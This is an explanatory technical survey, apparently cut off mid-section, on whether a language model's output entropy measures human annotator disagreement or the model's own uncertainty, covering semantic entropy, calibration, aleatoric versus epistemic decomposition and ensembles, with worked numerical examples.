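# Does a Language Model's Output Entropy Measure Human Agreement or the Model's Own Uncertainty?

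## Output distributions, entropy and the two things it is taken to measure

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. From these one can calculate probabilities for larger things, such as the possible answers to a question or the points on a rating scale. Any such set of probabilities is an output distribution, and its entropy measures how spread out it is. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. Researchers who evaluate models and people who use models to label data often compute entropy, but they do not always mean the same thing by it.

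*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reports how five people judged the statement "the dog is happy" against a description of a dog playing with a football. They could choose entailment (the statement is definitely true given the description), contradiction (definitely false) or neutral (the description does not settle it). Three chose neutral on the grounds that it is hard to tell whether a dog is happy, and two chose entailment because a dog at play most likely is. A language model given the same item might assign 60% to neutral, 40% to entailment and nothing to contradiction.

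There are two claims about that spread. The disagreement reading is that human raters tend to disagree where a model's entropy is high. The uncertainty reading is that the model lacks knowledge where its entropy is high, and that its answer there deserves less trust.

Either can be true without the other. A model whose training text is full of arguments about animal feelings could split its probability on the dog item and be right to do so, in which case the spread reflects people and not ignorance. Ask the same model about an obscure protein, where every biochemist would give the same answer, and it may spread its probability over several guesses. Then the spread reflects ignorance and there is no human disagreement for it to reflect. Some items are hard for everybody, and both readings hold. And sometimes neither does, because the spread comes from something incidental like the order of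 the options in the prompt. (Riedler and colleagues shuffle which letter stands for which label for this reason.)

Disagreement between people is also different from doubt within each person. The raters in that study reported their confidence on a scale from 1 to 6. They were still fairly confident on text items that split them three to two, averaging 4.67, compared with 5.39 on unanimous items.

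### Entropy in numbers

Shannon entropy, the standard version, is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{y} p(y)\,\log_2 p(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability of option $y$. For the dog item this gives 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32 = 0.97 bits, and the label with zero probability adds nothing. An even split between two labels would give exactly 1 bit, and an even split over three gives 1.58. Some papers use natural logarithms, which turn 0.97 bits into 0.67 "nats" without changing anything else.

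Normalised entropy is entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of options, so it runs from 0 to 1. This common range matters when comparing, for example, a three-label task with a ten-point scale. The dog item's normalised entropy is 0.97 / 1.58 = 0.61. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) applies the same formula to annotators' votes on images and to models' class probabilities, which makes the two numbers look comparable.

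Although the formula is the same, a model's entropy can take any value in the range, while five raters choosing among three labels can produce only five values: 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.72 bits for 4–1, 0.97 for 3–2, 1.37 for 3–1–1 and 1.52 for 2–2–1. Small panels can also miss disagreement. If 90% of a population would choose neutral, five people drawn at random will all agree about 59% of the time, and the item will enter the dataset with an entropy of zero.

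### Tokens, answers, meanings and ratings

Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution, either at one position or averaged over a response. It takes little compute to calculate, but as *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) points out, it does not account for what the tokens mean. For example, a model answering "What is the capital of France?" may split its probability among "Paris", "It's" and "The" as the first token. This raises token entropy even though all three openings can lead to the same answer.

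The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12, so a long answer can get a low probability just because it is long. The usual fix is length normalisation, which averages the tokens' log-probabilities instead of summing them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, though they concede that it has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

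Their main subject is semantic entropy, which ignores differences in wording between answers that mean the same thing. The method samples several answers to a question, puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of that question, adds up the probabilities within each group, and takes the entropy over groups. If token probabilities are unavailable, a "discrete" version estimates each group's probability from its share of the samples. Suppose ten samples are "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "France's capital Paris" twice and "Lyon" once. The entropy over strings is 1.85 bits, but grouping by meaning splits the samples nine to one and lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits.

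The grouping is a judgement and can be wrong. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, the question was when a broadcaster launched its digital service. Their procedure put answers with the full date and answers with only the year in separate groups, so it indicated uncertainty where there was arguably none.

Rating tasks avoid this problem because the options are fixed in advance. A model's rating distribution is the probability it gives to each label or scale point. Researchers can compare it directly with the human label distribution, which is the share of raters who chose each label.

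At each of these levels, entropy is a property of the question, not of any particular answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scores for a query from scores for a query together with one answer. On the dog item, the model gave 60% to one of "neutral" and "entailment" and 40% to the other, but its entropy is 0.97 bits whichever it answers.

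### Three ways to obtain a distribution

Reading token probabilities requires one pass through the model and access to its scores. Riedler and colleagues list the labels as options A, B and C, take the raw scores for those three letters as the next token, and rescale them to sum to 1. For yes/no ratings, *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that amount to "yes" and of all those that amount to "no". It discards the rest, including the "As" that opens a refusal like "As an AI model I cannot". *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) likewise combines the probabilities of "red", "Red" and versions that begin with a space.

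Excluding some answers and rescaling the rest can change the entropy considerably. Suppose a model gives 90% to a refusal and 5% each to "yes" and "no". If the refusal is excluded, the rescaled distribution is 50/50 and has an entropy of 1 bit, but it is based on only a tenth of the model's original probability. Output probabilities may also be unavailable. GPT-4 did not provide them when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so for that model they counted samples instead.

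Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question many times and counting the answers. It needs only the model's text, but it takes many calls per item, and too few calls give a poor estimate. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) draws five answers per question. If a model's true split between two answers is 60/40, five draws will all be the same about 9% of the time, giving an entropy of zero, and small samples understate entropy on average. The study also samples at a temperature of 0.7. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the probabilities and temperatures above 1 flatten them, so at 0.7 a 60/40 split becomes 64/36 before any answer is drawn. A variant of the method asks the question in several paraphrases, so the measured entropy also includes the model's sensitivity to phrasing.

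The remaining option is to ask the model to write the probabilities down. Asked how much people trust vaccines, with four possible answers, it might write [0.7, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05]. This takes one query and works with any model that can follow the format. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) used this method to get distributions over 300 airports because they judged token probabilities and repeated sampling infeasible at the scale of their experiments. But the numbers tend to be round. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work by Xiong and colleagues in which stated confidences were mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly multiples of five.

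The three may disagree on the same input, partly because they capture different sources of variability. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces the variability of a model's output to the input, the model's parameters, the token distribution and the decoding process that turns the distribution into text. Token probabilities capture the distribution before decoding, sampling adds the effect of the decoding settings, and paraphrasing adds the effect of the input's wording.

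A written distribution differs in a more basic way, because writing about a distribution is a different task from answering. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, showed this with a biased coin. They gave the model the probability of heads and told it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for "H" and "T" should have matched the number in the prompt but were badly off. The results were much closer when the model wrote out 30 flips or wrote the probabilities as text.

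The same study found a large gap between the two methods on real opinions. It measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). GPT-4's written distributions were on average 0.23 from those of the human groups it was simulating. Its token probabilities were 0.55 away, farther than if it had given every answer the same probability (0.36). Newer work also finds a gap between methods. *BehaviorBench* (2026) ranked models on nine tasks by how well they reproduced human response distributions, once with sampled distributions and once with written ones, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.51. Written distributions tended to be more accurate for general-purpose models, while models specialised in human behaviour did better with sampling.

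The phrase "the model's entropy" is incomplete without the method used to obtain the distribution. The method also affects which reading is plausible. If the model is asked how a population would answer, the distribution it writes is an estimate about people. Its entropy can be high even when the model has excellent information about how people split, so it is a poor measure of the model's own uncertainty.

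### Equal entropy is weaker than an equal distribution

On the earlier dog item, the raters split 60/40/0, with labels in the order neutral, entailment, contradiction. Here are three models, all with an entropy of 0.97 bits.

| Model's distribution | Entropy (bits) | Total variation from raters | KL divergence from raters (bits) | Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40/0 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
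| 40/60/0 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 0/40/60 | 0.97 | 0.60 | infinite | 0.60 |

All three models have the same entropy as the raters, but only the 60/40/0 model matches their distribution. The 40/60/0 model gives probability to the right two labels but favours the wrong one, and the 0/40/60 model favours a label that no rater chose. The entropies are equal because entropy depends only on the sizes of the probabilities, not on which labels they are assigned to.

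The distances in the table do depend on which label has which probability. Total variation is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. KL divergence averages, over the raters' distribution, the logarithm of the ratio between the raters' probability and the model's. It is infinite in the last row because the model gave zero probability to a label that three people picked. Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two, and its value is the same in either direction. It is worth checking whether a paper uses this divergence or its square root, which some authors, including Riedler and colleagues, report as the Jensen-Shannon distance. Taking the square root would turn the 0.03 and 0.60 above into 0.17 and 0.77.

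This happens with real annotators. Riedler and colleagues had the same five people judge 225 statements against a caption and then against the photograph it described. On 22 statements, the votes were split both times with the same entropy but a different mix of labels. On another 27, the raters were unanimous both times but switched from one label to another. In total, people's judgements changed while the entropy stayed the same in 49 of the 225 cases.

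### Rankings and calibration

Most tests of the disagreement reading check only whether a model's entropy ranks items in the same order as rater entropy, without requiring the values to match. The usual measure is the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. Suppose four items have rater entropies of 0, 0.72, 0.97 and 1.37 bits, and a model's entropies on them are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.04 bits. The rankings differ only in the order of the last two items, so the correlation is 0.8, even though the model is close to certain on all four items, including the one where people split three ways.

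*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) measures tracking and matching separately for yes/no labels, because a model can underestimate disagreement throughout and still track where it is higher or lower. Tracking is enough to rank items by disagreement and choose which to send to more raters, but a model used in place of the raters has to match their distribution of labels.

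The typical measure for the uncertainty reading is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two right answers have entropies of 0.2 and 0.9, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 1.3. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in three of the four possible pairs (all but 0.7 against 0.9), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Concordance extends this to outcomes with more than two levels, such as degrees of disagreement.

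A model is calibrated if its probabilities are accurate. Among the answers to which it gives 80%, about 80% should be right. When the outcome is a person's choice, about 60% of people should pick a label to which the model gives 60%. Where the text implies an exact probability, one can check calibration on a single item. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* uses passages that imply exact probabilities, such as 98/197 for "red" and 99/197 for "blue".

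Good ranking does not guarantee good calibration, or vice versa. A model that assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1 but very poor calibration. A model that assigns 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The two readings of entropy correspond roughly to an older distinction in statistics between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is spread that comes from the question or the population of raters, and more knowledge would not remove it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no amount of training data would allow a better prediction than 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know, and more data or a better model could reduce it. *The Illusion of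 Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two medical questions. The question of which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks has one answer, insulin, so any spread in a model's answers is epistemic. The question of which medication someone should take for type 2 diabetes has several plausible answers with different likelihoods, so even a model with full knowledge would spread its probability across them.

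Human disagreement is usually classed as aleatoric uncertainty, and Kang and colleagues list conflicting labels from annotators among its sources. That fits the earlier dog item, but it fits another item from Riedler and colleagues less well. This one pairs a photograph of two snarling black dogs with the statement that the pitbulls are snarling at one another. The raters split 2–2–1, largely over whether the dogs were pitbulls. Someone who knows dog breeds might settle that, so some human disagreement also comes from the raters' own lack of knowledge.

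The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, while missing knowledge calls for looking something up or deferring to someone else. In labelling, the corresponding remedies are to ask several people when the item is ambiguous and to ask one expert when knowledge is missing.

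The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point out that the uncertainty in an underspecified question seems irreducible until the model can ask the user what they meant. They also show that respectable definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. Suppose the data leave only two candidate models, one that assigns probability 1 to "yes" and one that assigns probability 1 to "no". Their average is 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit. A common definition treats the average entropy of the candidates (here 0) as aleatoric and the remainder, which is due to their disagreement, as epistemic (here the whole bit), so epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum. A rival definition is based on how many candidates are left, so with only two, epistemic uncertainty is close to zero. If every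 candidate had predicted 50/50, the average would also have had an entropy of 1 bit, but all of it would have been aleatoric under the common definition.

Tomov and colleagues use a definition that needs no set of candidates, only the true distribution of answers, $p^*$, and the model's distribution, $p$:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(p^*, p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

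CE is cross-entropy, the average negative log probability the model assigns to answers drawn from the true distribution. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same split for single tokens. If we treat the five raters' votes on the dog item as the true distribution, the aleatoric part is 0.97 bits for every model. The epistemic part is the value in the KL column of the table above, which is 0 for the 60/40/0 model, 0.12 for 40/60/0 and infinite for 0/40/60.

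Low entropy is no safer to interpret. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a model that gives the same wrong answer in all five samples, so its semantic entropy is zero. The aleatoric and epistemic parts of the formula both depend on $p^*$, but evaluators compute entropy from $p$ alone, and Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of $p$ alone can separate the two parts.

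## What mathematics says entropy can reveal about a model's ignorance

The split of cross-entropy that Tomov and colleagues use takes one step of algebra. If a model's loss on an answer $y$ is $-\log p(y)$, cross-entropy is its average loss on answers drawn from the true distribution $p^*$. Multiplying and dividing by $p^*(y)$ inside the logarithm gives two terms:

$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y) = \underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p^*(y)}_{H(p^*)} + \underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y)\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p)}$$

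Even a model that matched $p^*$ exactly would have an average loss of $H(p^*)$, so that term counts as aleatoric. The KL divergence is the extra loss from predicting $p$ instead of $p^*$. It is never negative, and it is zero only if $p = p^*$. Tomov and colleagues call it epistemic uncertainty because a better model could remove it.

That name assumes that a better model is possible. Tomov and colleagues state in a footnote that the model class must be able to represent $p^*$, so that any mismatch is reducible in principle. They also set aside questions that are ambiguous only because of their wording, since a clarification would resolve those. Their definition covers every mismatch, whatever its cause, including errors that are hard to call ignorance. For example, if post-training leads a model to answer "metformin" every time someone asks for a type 2 diabetes drug, its KL divergence is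 high even if the base model had the proportions right.

### When only one answer is right

When a question has a single right answer $y^*$, the true distribution has zero entropy and the KL divergence reduces to $-\log p(y^*)$. Epistemic uncertainty then depends only on the probability the model gives to the right answer. An evaluator who doesn't know the right answer can't calculate this uncertainty, but can bound it using the model's entropy.

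Tomov and colleagues prove that high entropy implies high epistemic uncertainty in this setting. For example, if there are three possible answers and the entropy is 1.5 bits, no answer can have a probability above 50%, and one reaches 50% only when the other two have 25% each. The right answer therefore has a probability of at most 50%, so epistemic uncertainty is at least 1 bit.

The guarantee weakens as the number of possible answers grows. With 101 answers, a model that gives 86% probability to the right one and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of about 1.5 bits, but its epistemic uncertainty is only about 0.2 bits. Open-ended questions can have very many possible answers, so a moderately high entropy guarantees little there.

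Low entropy offers no such guarantee for a single question, because a model can be confidently wrong. When entropy is 0.47 bits or less, the model gives one answer a probability of at least 90%. Epistemic uncertainty is at most 0.15 bits if that answer is right, but at least 3.32 bits if it is wrong, because the right answer then has a probability of at most 10%.

But confident errors must be rare if the model's average loss is small, because each one has a large loss. Suppose the average loss is 0.3 bits per question. Each confident error has a loss of at least 3.32 bits, so confident errors can make up at most 0.3 / 3.32 = 9% of all questions. If the model has low entropy on 80% of questions, at most 9/80 = 11% of those low-entropy questions are confident errors. On at least 89% of them, then, epistemic uncertainty is no more than 0.15 bits. With an average loss of 2 bits, this guaranteed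 share drops from 89% to 25%.

This guarantee holds for the whole set of questions used to measure the loss, but not necessarily for every subset. If only a few of the questions concern proteins, a model with a small average loss on general trivia could still be confidently wrong about most obscure proteins.

Most tests of uncertainty methods for language models use questions with one accepted answer. Tomov and colleagues argue that the methods do well in those tests because, when there is only one accepted answer, the two bounds force entropy and epistemic uncertainty to rise and fall together.

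### When several answers are valid

Both bounds rely on $p^*$ giving all its probability to one answer. Tomov and colleagues prove that without this assumption, no function of $p$ alone can separate the two parts. Their proof considers any model distribution $p$ over $K$ answers. If $p^*$ equals $p$, the KL divergence is zero. If $p^*$ instead gives all its probability to the model's least likely answer, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer. That probability is at most $1/K$, so the divergence is at least $\log K$. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, and so is any score calculated from it, including entropy, the top probability and the gap between the top two answers.

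Here are two predictions on a question with two possible answers, each compared with several possible truths.

| Model's distribution | Model's entropy (bits) | True distribution | Aleatoric part (bits) | Epistemic part (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 50/50 | 1 | 0 |
| 50/50 | 1 | 100/0 | 0 | 1 |
| 90/10 | 0.47 | 90/10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 0.47 | 100/0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 90/10 | 0.47 | 50/50 | 1 | 0.74 |
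| 90/10 | 0.47 | 0/100 | 0 | 3.32 |

For the 50/50 prediction, the total uncertainty is 1 bit under both truths, but it is all aleatoric if the truth is 50/50 and all epistemic if the truth is 100/0. The 90/10 prediction has less than half the entropy, but it is the worse prediction if people are evenly split.

The proof concerns a single question whose true distribution is completely unknown to the evaluator. It does not show whether entropy and KL divergence correlate across a particular dataset, though in Tomov and colleagues' own tests on ambiguous questions, entropy ranked items only somewhat better than chance.

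Ambiguity is a problem only when the evaluator doesn't know how ambiguous a question is, a point Tomov and colleagues also make in an appendix. Suppose an evaluator knows that the true split is 50/50 for every question in a set. By the table, the 50/50 prediction then has no epistemic uncertainty, while the 90/10 prediction, which has lower entropy, has 0.74 bits. An evaluator who knows how ambiguous the questions are can therefore still use entropy, but may have to treat low entropy, rather than high, as the sign of epistemic uncertainty.

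Calibration does not remove the difficulty either. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) applies the same split to a language model's training loss, which is also a cross-entropy, averaged over many contexts. It shows that a fully calibrated model's average entropy equals its average loss, so it is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts. Pretrained models seem close to fully calibrated, since recalibrating 45 public checkpoints lowered their loss by less than 0.34%.

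A calibrated model can still be very ignorant. Imagine a thousand yes/no questions, each with a definite answer, half of which are "yes". A model that gives 50/50 every time is perfectly calibrated, and its entropy of 1 bit per question is entirely epistemic. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a model that ignores the context and always assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language.

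The impossibility result leaves open the use of other information. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, accept the result and add two output components to a classifier. The aleatoric component learns to predict the entropy of annotators' votes, and the epistemic component learns to predict the classifier's error. If three of five annotators mark a concept as positive and two as unknown, the target for the aleatoric component is 0.67 nats, the same as the rater entropy of the dog item.

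Standard methods calculate both estimates from the same predictions. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a benchmark of nineteen such methods in which the two estimates had Spearman correlations of at least 0.78. Training the components separately removes this built-in link, but it requires items that several people have labelled. It also does not ensure that each component measures what it should, which Mukherjee and colleagues say needs its own tests.

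### Beliefs about a distribution

A weather forecaster can be certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can give 20% as a best estimate while being very unsure of it for lack of data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) use this example in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* to show that a single probability leaves out how sure the forecaster is of it. Representing that requires a distribution over distributions, which is a belief about which probabilities are right.

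Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown facts that fix the right probabilities, $p_\theta$ for the distribution of answers given those facts, and $\bar p$ for the average of $p_\theta$ over the belief. The entropy of the average splits into

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[H(p_\theta)]}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

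This is the general form of the common definition used in the earlier example of two candidate models. Expected entropy is the aleatoric part, and mutual information is the epistemic part. Learning $\theta$ would, on average, reduce uncertainty about the answer by the mutual information, leaving the expected entropy.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) applies this split to predictions of how a pool of experts would label an item. When the labels are "yes" and "no", the belief about the share of experts who would say "yes" is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of "yes" and "no" votes. Beta(1,1) treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, while Beta(50,50) has about 95% of its weight between 40% and 60%.

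Both beliefs have an average share of 50%, so the next vote is a coin flip and total entropy is 1 bit. The expected entropy of Beta($a$,$b$), in nats, is

$$\psi(a+b+1) - \frac{a}{a+b}\,\psi(a+1) - \frac{b}{a+b}\,\psi(b+1)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which satisfies $\psi(n+1)=\psi(n)+1/n$. For Beta(1,1) this gives $\psi(3)-\psi(2) = 1/2$ nat, or 0.721 bits. For Beta(50,50) it gives $1/51 + 1/52 + \dots + 1/100 = 0.688$ nats, or 0.993 bits. Mutual information is what remains of the 1 bit.

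| Belief about the share of "yes" | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| Beta(50,50) | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

An output of 50/50 is consistent with either belief. Entropy depends on the average prediction and not on the amount of evidence behind it, so Lail gets the amount of evidence from elsewhere: the number of expert labels already collected for the item, plus a fitted estimate of how many labels the model's own prediction is worth. (Lail then uses mutual information to choose which items to send to experts.)

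Mutual information equals the average of $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|\bar p)$ over the belief, so if the belief is sound, it is the expected value of the epistemic uncertainty in Tomov and colleagues' split, which is also a KL divergence. The actual KL divergence can be very different. If the belief is Beta(50,50) but every expert would say "yes", mutual information is 0.007 bits and the KL divergence is 1 bit. If the belief is Beta(1,1) and the experts are evenly divided, mutual information is 0.279 bits and the KL divergence is zero.

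### Ensembles

A language model does not come with a belief over $\theta$, so researchers usually train several models separately and use the disagreement among them to estimate mutual information. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the models' averaged prediction, so large disagreement implies high entropy. When there is one right answer, high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty, and so large disagreement does too.

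When a question has several valid answers, the guarantee no longer holds. Tomov and colleagues imagine an ensemble in which each member is certain of a different answer, while all the answers are actually equally likely. Disagreement is at its maximum, yet the averaged prediction matches the true distribution exactly, so its KL divergence is zero. The disagreement is therefore a misleading sign of error in the combined prediction, although it is arguably a fair warning about the individual members, each of which is badly wrong.

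Ensembles can also miss errors, because models with similar designs and training data tend to make the same ones. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measure this by splitting the average member's epistemic loss in two. The "visible" part is how much pooling the members' predictions reduces the loss, which is zero if they all agree. The "invisible" part is the epistemic loss that remains after pooling. Across several model families, the invisible part shrank faster than the visible part as models grew, so ensembles of larger models appear to reveal a larger share of their epistemic uncertainty. Calculating how fast that share grows requires an estimate of the irreducible loss, which nobody knows exactly.

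Training several large models from scratch is expensive, and the cheaper options lose much of the disagreement between models. The law that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted implies that models sharing the first half of their training have about 63% less spread than independently trained ones. Another popular method, LoRA, trains small add-on modules for a single pretrained model. Pairs of models that differed only in these add-ons had a quarter to half the spread of full copies that branched off at the same late point in training.

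Agreement between networks can even result from good training. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a problem with two types of input, A and B. One hidden coin flip fixes the label of every type-B input, while the labels of type-A inputs are random and unrelated to the flip. The available data are all type A, but the task is to predict the label of a type-B input. Since the data contain no information about the flip, the best prediction is 50/50. Networks trained on many instances of this problem, each with its own hidden flip, all converge on 50/50 and stop disagreeing, even though they still have no information about the flip.

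Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks, on a version in which type-B labels matched the hidden flip 90% of the time. During training, the estimated mutual information fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats, while the correct value stayed at 0.368 nats.

The opposite error is also possible. When a model has more parameters than data points, many parameter settings fit the data equally well, and the random starting values determine which one training reaches. Young shows that, in linear models of this kind, doubling the scale of the starting values quadruples the variance of the ensemble's predictions, even though the data are the same.

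These are toy models, and real language models still disagree with one another. The rates in Ravanbakhsh and colleagues imply that the spread shrinks slowly, by roughly 24% to 37% for a tenfold increase in parameters, depending on the model family. But language models train on the same log loss that produced the collapse in Young's experiment, so low disagreement among them is weak evidence of knowledge.

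### The dispute over the two-way split

Several researchers think the problem comes from dividing uncertainty into only two categories. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) point out that "aleatoric" has referred to at least four quantities, which can differ. They are the entropy of the training data, the entropy of the evaluation data, the expected entropy in the Bayesian split, and the entropy a model would still have after unlimited data. By the same reasoning, mutual information is only an estimate of how much unlimited data would reduce a model's entropy. The researchers tested this estimate on models simple enough for exact calculation and found that it could be far off when data were scarce.

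Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, also find incoherencies in using expected entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty. They question whether the two kinds of uncertainty should add up to a total. For language models, Ou and colleagues call the two-way split too crude, so they trace variability to four sources.

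The labels can even be swapped. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work by Hou and colleagues in treating the meaning of the question, rather than the model's parameters, as the unknown. Its example is "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could be about teams or players. If a model always answers "the New York Yankees" on the team reading and "Yogi Berra" on the player reading, and the readings are equally likely, total entropy is 1 bit. Knowing the reading would remove all of it, so mutual information is also 1 bit and expected entropy is zero.

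In the standard split, that bit would be epistemic. Walha and colleagues call it aleatoric because it comes from the question's ambiguity, and they treat the expected entropy as epistemic. Both choices are sensible. The formula splits entropy by whichever unknown we pick, and we have to decide separately what kind of uncertainty that unknown represents.

Young objects to the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove. In the hidden-flip problem without noise, mutual information is 1 bit, so all the uncertainty is epistemic by the standard measure. Yet no amount of type-A data reduces it, so it is not epistemic by the standard definition. One type-B example would remove it completely. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only a different source of data would reduce. A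 language model's uncertainty about a fact recorded only in a company's private files would belong to the second part, because more web text would not reduce it but the document containing the fact would.

Young accepts that there is no contradiction if "reducible" always meant reducible by some kind of data, but notes that many systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the kind they already have. Doing so in the hidden-flip problem would waste money.

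The arithmetic holds despite these objections. The replacement that Bickford Smith and colleagues propose includes the cross-entropy split as a special case. They start from a decision, a loss function and a reference distribution that serves as the truth. They measure how far a model is from the reference by taking the model's expected loss and subtracting the expected loss of acting on the reference itself. With log loss, this difference is the KL divergence. They also divide uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts, provided one specifies the loss, the learning method and how new data will be collected. Tomov and colleagues' impossibility result also still holds, because it concerns KL divergence, whether or not one calls it epistemic.

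The aleatoric part of a question's uncertainty depends on what one compares the model with. On the dog item, a model that gives 60% to neutral and 40% to entailment matches the five raters' votes, so its KL divergence from them is zero. The same prediction would have a KL divergence of 0.74 bits if the dataset's editors had instead declared neutral the only correct label, and 1.32 bits if they had chosen entailment. The model's entropy is 0.97 bits in all three cases.

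## Tests on questions with one right answer

Some datasets, usually of trivia or school mathematics questions, accept only one answer to each question. Spread in a model's answers to these questions cannot reflect a legitimate difference of opinion, so evaluators can test whether entropy measures the model's own uncertainty by checking whether it is higher where the model is wrong. These tests cannot show whether entropy measures human agreement, because they involve no raters who could disagree.

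The model gives a main answer to each question, and a grader marks it right or wrong against the dataset's reference answer. A separate calculation gives the question an entropy score. AUROC measures how often a wrong answer has a higher score than a right one. Kang and colleagues note that, in practice, people choose a threshold and flag every answer that scores above it.

Farquhar and colleagues took 400 test questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia, Wikipedia, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. They left out any passages containing the answers that came with a dataset, because the models made too few mistakes with them. They generated the main answer at a temperature of 0.1, which nearly always gives the model's most likely answer, and ten more at a temperature of 1 to calculate entropy.

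### How semantic entropy works

Before 2023, common uncertainty scores included P(True) and entropy over the exact wording of answers. P(True), from Kadavath and colleagues, is the probability a model gives to "True" when shown a proposed answer. Entropy over exact wording counts different phrasings of the same answer as uncertainty, so Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal published a revised version in *Nature* in 2024.

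One of their examples is a question about a cancer drug, "What is the target of Sotorasib?" The right answer is a mutated protein called KRAS G12C, but a model may answer G12D. Suppose it gives ten answers: "KRAS G12C" four times, "It targets KRAS G12C" twice, "KRAS G12D" three times and "KRAS" once.

The first answer starts a group, and the algorithm compares each later answer with one member of every existing group. A second language model, given the question and both answers, checks whether each answer implies the other. "KRAS G12C" implies "KRAS" but not the reverse, so the two answers go in separate groups.

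| Group | Answers in it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 |
| KRAS | 1 | 0.1 |

Semantic entropy is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.30 bits, compared with 1.85 bits over the exact strings. If the judge had put "KRAS" in the first group, the result would have been 0.88 bits. Kuhn and colleagues checked their judge against 300 hand-labelled cases. It was accurate on 92.7% of those from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and 95.5% of those from CoQA, whose questions are about a passage the model can see.

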